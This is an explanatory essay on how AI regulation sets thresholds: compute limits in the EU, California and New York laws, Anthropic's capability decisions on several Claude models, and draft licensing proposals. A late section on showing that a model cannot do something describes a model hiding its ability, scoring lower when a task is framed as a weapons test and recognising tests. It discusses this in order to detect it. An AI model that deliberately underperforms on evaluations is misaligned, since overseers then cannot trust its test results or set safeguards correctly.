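### The figures in three laws

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, give the figures for the main laws that use this method.

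| Law | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | General-purpose model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | General-purpose model; extra duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million, or a model trained on the outputs of such a model |

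New York's legislature has since rewritten its law through the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaces the earlier text with a new article. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the final law focuses on the most capable models and places most duties on large developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act creates a legal presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can add models below the line. The Commission's stated reason for the presumption is that the capabilities of models above the line are "not yet well enough understood". This is close to premise 3, the claim that ignorance justifies a presumption, except that it applies only to very large general-purpose models. The consequences are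 also milder, since the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but doesn't need permission to sell the model.

### The training compute of a spam filter

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a Transformer with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

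Google hasn't published the size of Gmail's filter, so this estimate assumes a neural filter with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion messages of 200 tokens each. Its training takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰. A naive Bayes filter learns mainly by counting words, so at one addition per word, the same messages take only 2 × 10¹¹ operations. For comparison, the table includes a language model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens.

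| System | Training compute | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes filter | 2 × 10¹¹ | 50 trillion times smaller |
| Neural filter | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83,000 times smaller |
| Large language model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 times larger |

Even if the neural filter were a thousand times bigger, it would fall well short of every threshold in the three laws. Large recommenders come closer. By the same formula, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter advertising model would reach the EU's threshold after about 240 trillion tokens. The threshold still wouldn't apply, because it covers general-purpose models and this model only ranks advertisements.

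A compute threshold therefore separates spam filters from frontier models by a huge margin, and applying it doesn't require understanding how either works internally. The developer can also calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts.

### Where training compute misleads

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as Transformers trained on more than six times as many tokens. If the same saving were possible for a larger model that would otherwise take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would take only 5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold with the same abilities. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save even more computation, which is why New York's original text mentioned it.

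More computation at the time of use also makes a model more capable. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations.

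Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ to reason through a million. The longer run uses a thousand times as much computation, but the amount used to train the model is the same. Someone can also run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the threshold.

Even the amount of computation used in training is open to argument. Developers often restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and they use models to write training data for other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation wasted in the failed run and the computation spent writing the data should count. A developer just below the threshold has an obvious reason to exclude both.

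The threshold also covers models that pose little danger. An inefficient developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model no better than one a competitor trained with a tenth as many. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop training just short of it and release models that make avoidable mistakes.

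A compute threshold can also miss small models that are dangerous. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, he objected that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded, had partly dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

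These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons not to use it to decide which models to examine closely, especially if a regulator can add or remove models from that group, as the Commission can. The money wasted on examining a harmless model could be far less than the losses from overlooking a dangerous one.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Several AI companies have adopted frameworks that set thresholds for abilities themselves. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. To avoid the stricter safeguards, Anthropic therefore needed evidence that the model was well below the threshold.

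The threshold that mattered in 2025 was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, did not need the stricter safeguards, but thought a model in the near future might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) recounts that the company began preparing them.

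Anthropic's *System card* for the next model, Claude Opus 4, covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, long virology tasks, and tests of whether it could design DNA that would evade suppliers' screening. After these tests, Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out. Under the policy, being unable to rule it out was enough reason to apply the stricter safeguards, so Anthropic released Opus 4 with them. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards.

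As a safeguard against misuse, Anthropic trained classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They target long, step-by-step help rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. To prevent theft of the weights, the company adopted more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights filled 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to copy them, and somebody would probably notice the transfer in that time.

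The decision is an example of a default that treats a model as unsafe until shown otherwise. Anthropic had to produce evidence that its model was below the threshold. The evidence fell short, so the company released the model with more protection rather than delaying it. Under the rule that weighs expected harm, pH, against the loss from withholding a system, D, this made the loss from failing to meet the burden of proof much smaller. It is easier to put that burden on a developer when failure doesn't keep the product off the market.

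Like spam filters, the classifiers are trained models that sort text into allowed and blocked, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic could test them by attacking them and counting the failures, and it also paid outsiders to look for ways past them. Testers can check the classifiers fairly well, which they can't do for the system Anthropic used them to guard.

The company was still judging its own model under rules it could change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define the fourth level, although Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October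 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. A developer can be sincere about its thresholds and still find reasons to move them when a product is ready, and a law would at least give that decision to someone else.

### The judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's newer policy has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *Section 2*, an outside summary of tests on an earlier Claude model, reports that the version adopted in February 2026 focuses less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Accordingly, the company considers its models' capabilities together with their safeguards in its risk reports.

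Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) put the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Its results differed only modestly from those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. It released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for comparable models.

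Two months later Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic gave teams a research problem and the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

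Assuming an eight-hour working day, the teams produced about 120 hours' worth of work in a 16-hour exercise. Yet no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

The verdict depends on which of these results matters more. Mythos 5.2 might well have crossed a threshold for speeding up research. But according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The threshold used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Under the new wording, a model's poor judgement is strong evidence that it falls below the threshold. Anthropic calls the change a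 clarification, but a model that greatly helps a competent team without replacing its best scientist seems more likely to cross the old threshold than the new one.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it above. He expects that some model will eventually make a sudden jump, and is not convinced that this method would catch it in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much Anthropic's case depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Trials with teams of experts are slow, so the evidence may lag behind the models.

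Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. The two versions are equally opaque and have the same underlying abilities, so they are treated differently only because of who can do what with them.

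A separate threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development over a sustained period. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who cites this estimate, objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The estimate is compatible with either position, because 1.9 is just under a doubling and 3 is well over it. Reading the model's weights wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about how much faster the company works with AI.

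### A single number for capability

A simple score for capability is appealing because expert trials are slow and leave room for judgement. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A regulator could set a series of limits on it, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

Suppose a model reads two words of a text and had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. For n words:

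perplexity = 1 / (product of the probabilities)^(1/n)

The product here is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives the actual words higher probabilities, so it has a lower perplexity.

The measure takes little work, since nobody has to design a weapons test or find the right way to ask the model for help. It also exempts spam filters automatically, because a neural filter labels messages instead of predicting the next word, and so has no prediction score that could pass a limit.

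However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many in the industry expect frontier developers to rely more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes.

Two models can have the same perplexity even if one has had months of extra practice at breaking into computers. That practice makes the model much more dangerous but doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that has reached the limit could keep improving its model this way. Training compute has the same weakness here, since both measures reflect a model's general training more than the skills it has learned since. Perplexity could still be useful as a warning that a model is worth examining.

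### A draft law with a two-page form

The Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, has published two draft laws that combine a compute threshold with a judgement about capability. The earlier draft would create a federal office for advanced AI, with a permit system and emergency powers, according to the Center's *Release* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz goes through that draft's clauses in *RTFB*.

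The 2024 draft sorts AI systems by concern:

- A low-concern system has no abilities likely to pose major security risks. At first, this means any system whose final training run took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer apparently has no duties.
- A medium-concern system is above that figure and has a small chance of acquiring a dangerous ability. The developer registers the training plan in advance and tests the system every month. If it scores 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks, training must stop.
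- A high-concern system has a dangerous ability, or is so near the frontier that it poses threats "not yet fully understood". It needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and release.

Another level, for systems of extremely high concern, brings further precautions.

The draft also provides a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised systems. Mowshowitz lists self-driving cars, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators as examples. He doesn't list spam filters, though fraud detection is similar. Spam filters would hardly need the form anyway, because the neural filter in the earlier calculation used about 8,000 times less computation than the 10²⁴ threshold at which duties begin. The form would matter for a specialised system large enough to require a permit.

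Mowshowitz doubts that specialisation is the right test, because image generators could do alarming things and a regulator has to know that a system will be used only as its developer describes. He would base the fast track mostly on a system's underlying abilities. But he thinks it is sensible to leave alone someone who adapts an existing language model to run a recommendation engine.

He worries more about the permits. The office would score each application on factors such as the developer's reputation and evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", with no fixed requirements that guarantee approval. A company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it released, and officials could favour companies they liked. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint.

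The second draft, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a year later, covers fewer systems. It exempts narrow AI with limited applications and any developer who spends less than $1 billion on training. For the remaining systems, independent auditors would have to confirm adequate safeguards against catastrophe before the government issued a permit for release. A spam filter would be exempt as narrow AI, so its maker would not need to file a short form.

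Under both drafts, the most capable systems are presumed unsafe until shown to be safe, but spam filters are not. Critics who say advocates want to license every trained model are therefore wrong about this proposal, though its permits may still be unworkable.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to companies instead of models. In their example, a law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. They don't settle what the duties should be, which could range from publishing information about risky activities to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

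American regulators approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a company because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks. Spies might steal a developer's valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage its security, and a rule about a model's properties would miss both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a skilled agent gets help from a weaker model that knows about pathogens.

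Companies could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. But if a small company can one day build a cheap copy of a model that helps with biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold won't cover that company, and the two admit they have no very good solution.

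A start-up that makes only spam filters would be exempt under this proposal. Google would be covered because of its frontier research, but work on its spam filter wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, which includes only research on general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the regulation of narrow systems to others.

One objection to capability thresholds is that a law that applies only to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The objection is serious if the threshold takes effect when someone finds the ability. It has much less force against the rule Anthropic followed in 2025, under which a company that hasn't looked must adopt the stricter safeguards anyway. But that rule works only if somebody can show that a model lacks an ability.

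### Showing that a model can't do something

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't complete it under those conditions. The model may lack the ability, it may not have tried, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A developer who could read the model might look for the ability directly. Opacity is therefore a problem again, because the developer has to infer the model's limits from its behaviour.

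In the tests of Mythos 5.2, the teams reported significant practical problems that were due to the software around the model and not necessarily to the model itself. If better software would have raised their scores, the tests underestimated what the model could do for a well-prepared group.

Lack of effort is harder to detect, because a model might do worse on some kinds of work without reporting it. Suppose it completes 10 per cent of a set of virology tasks when testers describe them as a weapons test, and 16 per cent when testers describe them as vaccine research.

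If a regulator had set a threshold at 13 per cent of the tasks, the model would have fallen below it under one description and above it under the other, although its weights were the same.

A model might hold back like this because it was trained to avoid dangerous work. The low score would be reassuring if the model did an equally bad job for a terrorist, but a terrorist might disguise the purpose of the work, or steal the weights and train the reluctance away.

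Testers can look for such a gap by changing the description of a task while keeping the task the same. They can also work with a copy of the model that has had less safety training, or train a copy on the task itself, which makes it harder for an ability to stay hidden. Each method narrows the range of what the model might be able to do, but none shows that the testers have found its upper limit. The range is wider if the model can recognise tests.

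Anthropic argues that misalignment poses little risk partly because its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic still assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The risk report relies partly on models' limited abilities. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from deliberate underperformance. But the public version is partly redacted, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

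If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the argument for its safety doesn't apply to a stronger model that its developer trains later. In September METR (2026) looked at Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results testers can check. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

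A readable model would be easier to test in some ways, since testers could check whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or effort. They would still need to test it, because what a model can do also depends on its tools, the other models it works with, and how long it has to think, none of which is in its weights.

### A default in two steps

None of these difficulties arises for a spam filter. However opaque it is, it can only put a message in the inbox or the junk folder, so it can't explain how to culture a virus or break into a computer. Its developer can establish this without understanding the network, because engineers write the design of its outputs by hand and can read it.

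A regulator could therefore apply the burden of proof in two steps. First, the developer fills in a short form about what the system can output, which tools it can operate, how much computation its training took, and whether the training data included specialised material on subjects such as pathogens. If the answers show that the listed dangerous abilities are impossible or extremely implausible, the developer has met the burden. Otherwise, the regulator presumes that the system is above the threshold, and the developer must either show that it is below or adopt safeguards good enough for a system above it.

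| System | What it can output | Result of the form |
|---|---|---|
| Neural spam filter | Inbox or junk | Cleared |
| Recommender for a social feed | An order for posts that people wrote | Cleared |
| Small model that designs genetic sequences | Genetic sequences | Further evidence needed |
| Frontier agent | Text, code and actions on a computer | Further evidence needed |

The maker of an ordinary system might spend 15 minutes on the form. At $100 an hour, that is $25, far below the €6,000 to €7,000 that the European Commission expected full compliance to cost. The American rule for new medical devices also lets harmless products out of a strict class, but the process can take months. The form is quicker because makers only have to say whether a listed kind of catastrophe is possible, and other laws cover other harms. A recommender that makes political argument angrier would pass, but a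 large platform would still have to assess that risk under the Digital Services Act.

The form has to cover more than size, because the model for genetic sequences might be no larger than a spam filter, but its outputs could be dangerous in themselves. A mail provider would also have to file a new form if it added a feature that writes replies with a language model, because the product's outputs would no longer be limited to two folders.

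Some companies already build narrow products on top of frontier models. A small business could use such a model to label each email as junk or not, and pass on only the label. The business would get through the form in minutes, as long as nobody could use its product to get anything else out of the model. The model's developer would have gone through the longer process once, for all its customers. Mowshowitz draws much the same distinction, and would leave alone a recommendation engine built on somebody else's model.

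Companies might answer falsely, as they might on any form they complete themselves, but fines and random checks would deter most false answers. An inspector could easily check whether a product writes text or operates a computer, so a developer would find it hard to pass off a frontier agent as a spam filter.

The agent's developer would then have to make a case like the one Anthropic made for Mythos 5.2, and the regulator could dispute it on several grounds. The regulator might think that 15 days of work in 16 hours matters more than a feasibility score of 3 out of 10. It might want testers who don't depend on the developer for information, or tests that vary the stated purpose of a task to see whether the model is holding back. A rule that fixed the deciding score in advance would prevent some of these disputes, but developers would then know which score to keep low.

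If people could not agree that the agent was below the threshold, its developer could still release it with the safeguards required above the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Inspecting the model could help settle the disagreement sooner if inspection ever became good enough to show that the agent had no hidden skill with pathogens. But if inspection showed that it did have the skill, the developer would still need the safeguards, however well everyone understood how the model worked.
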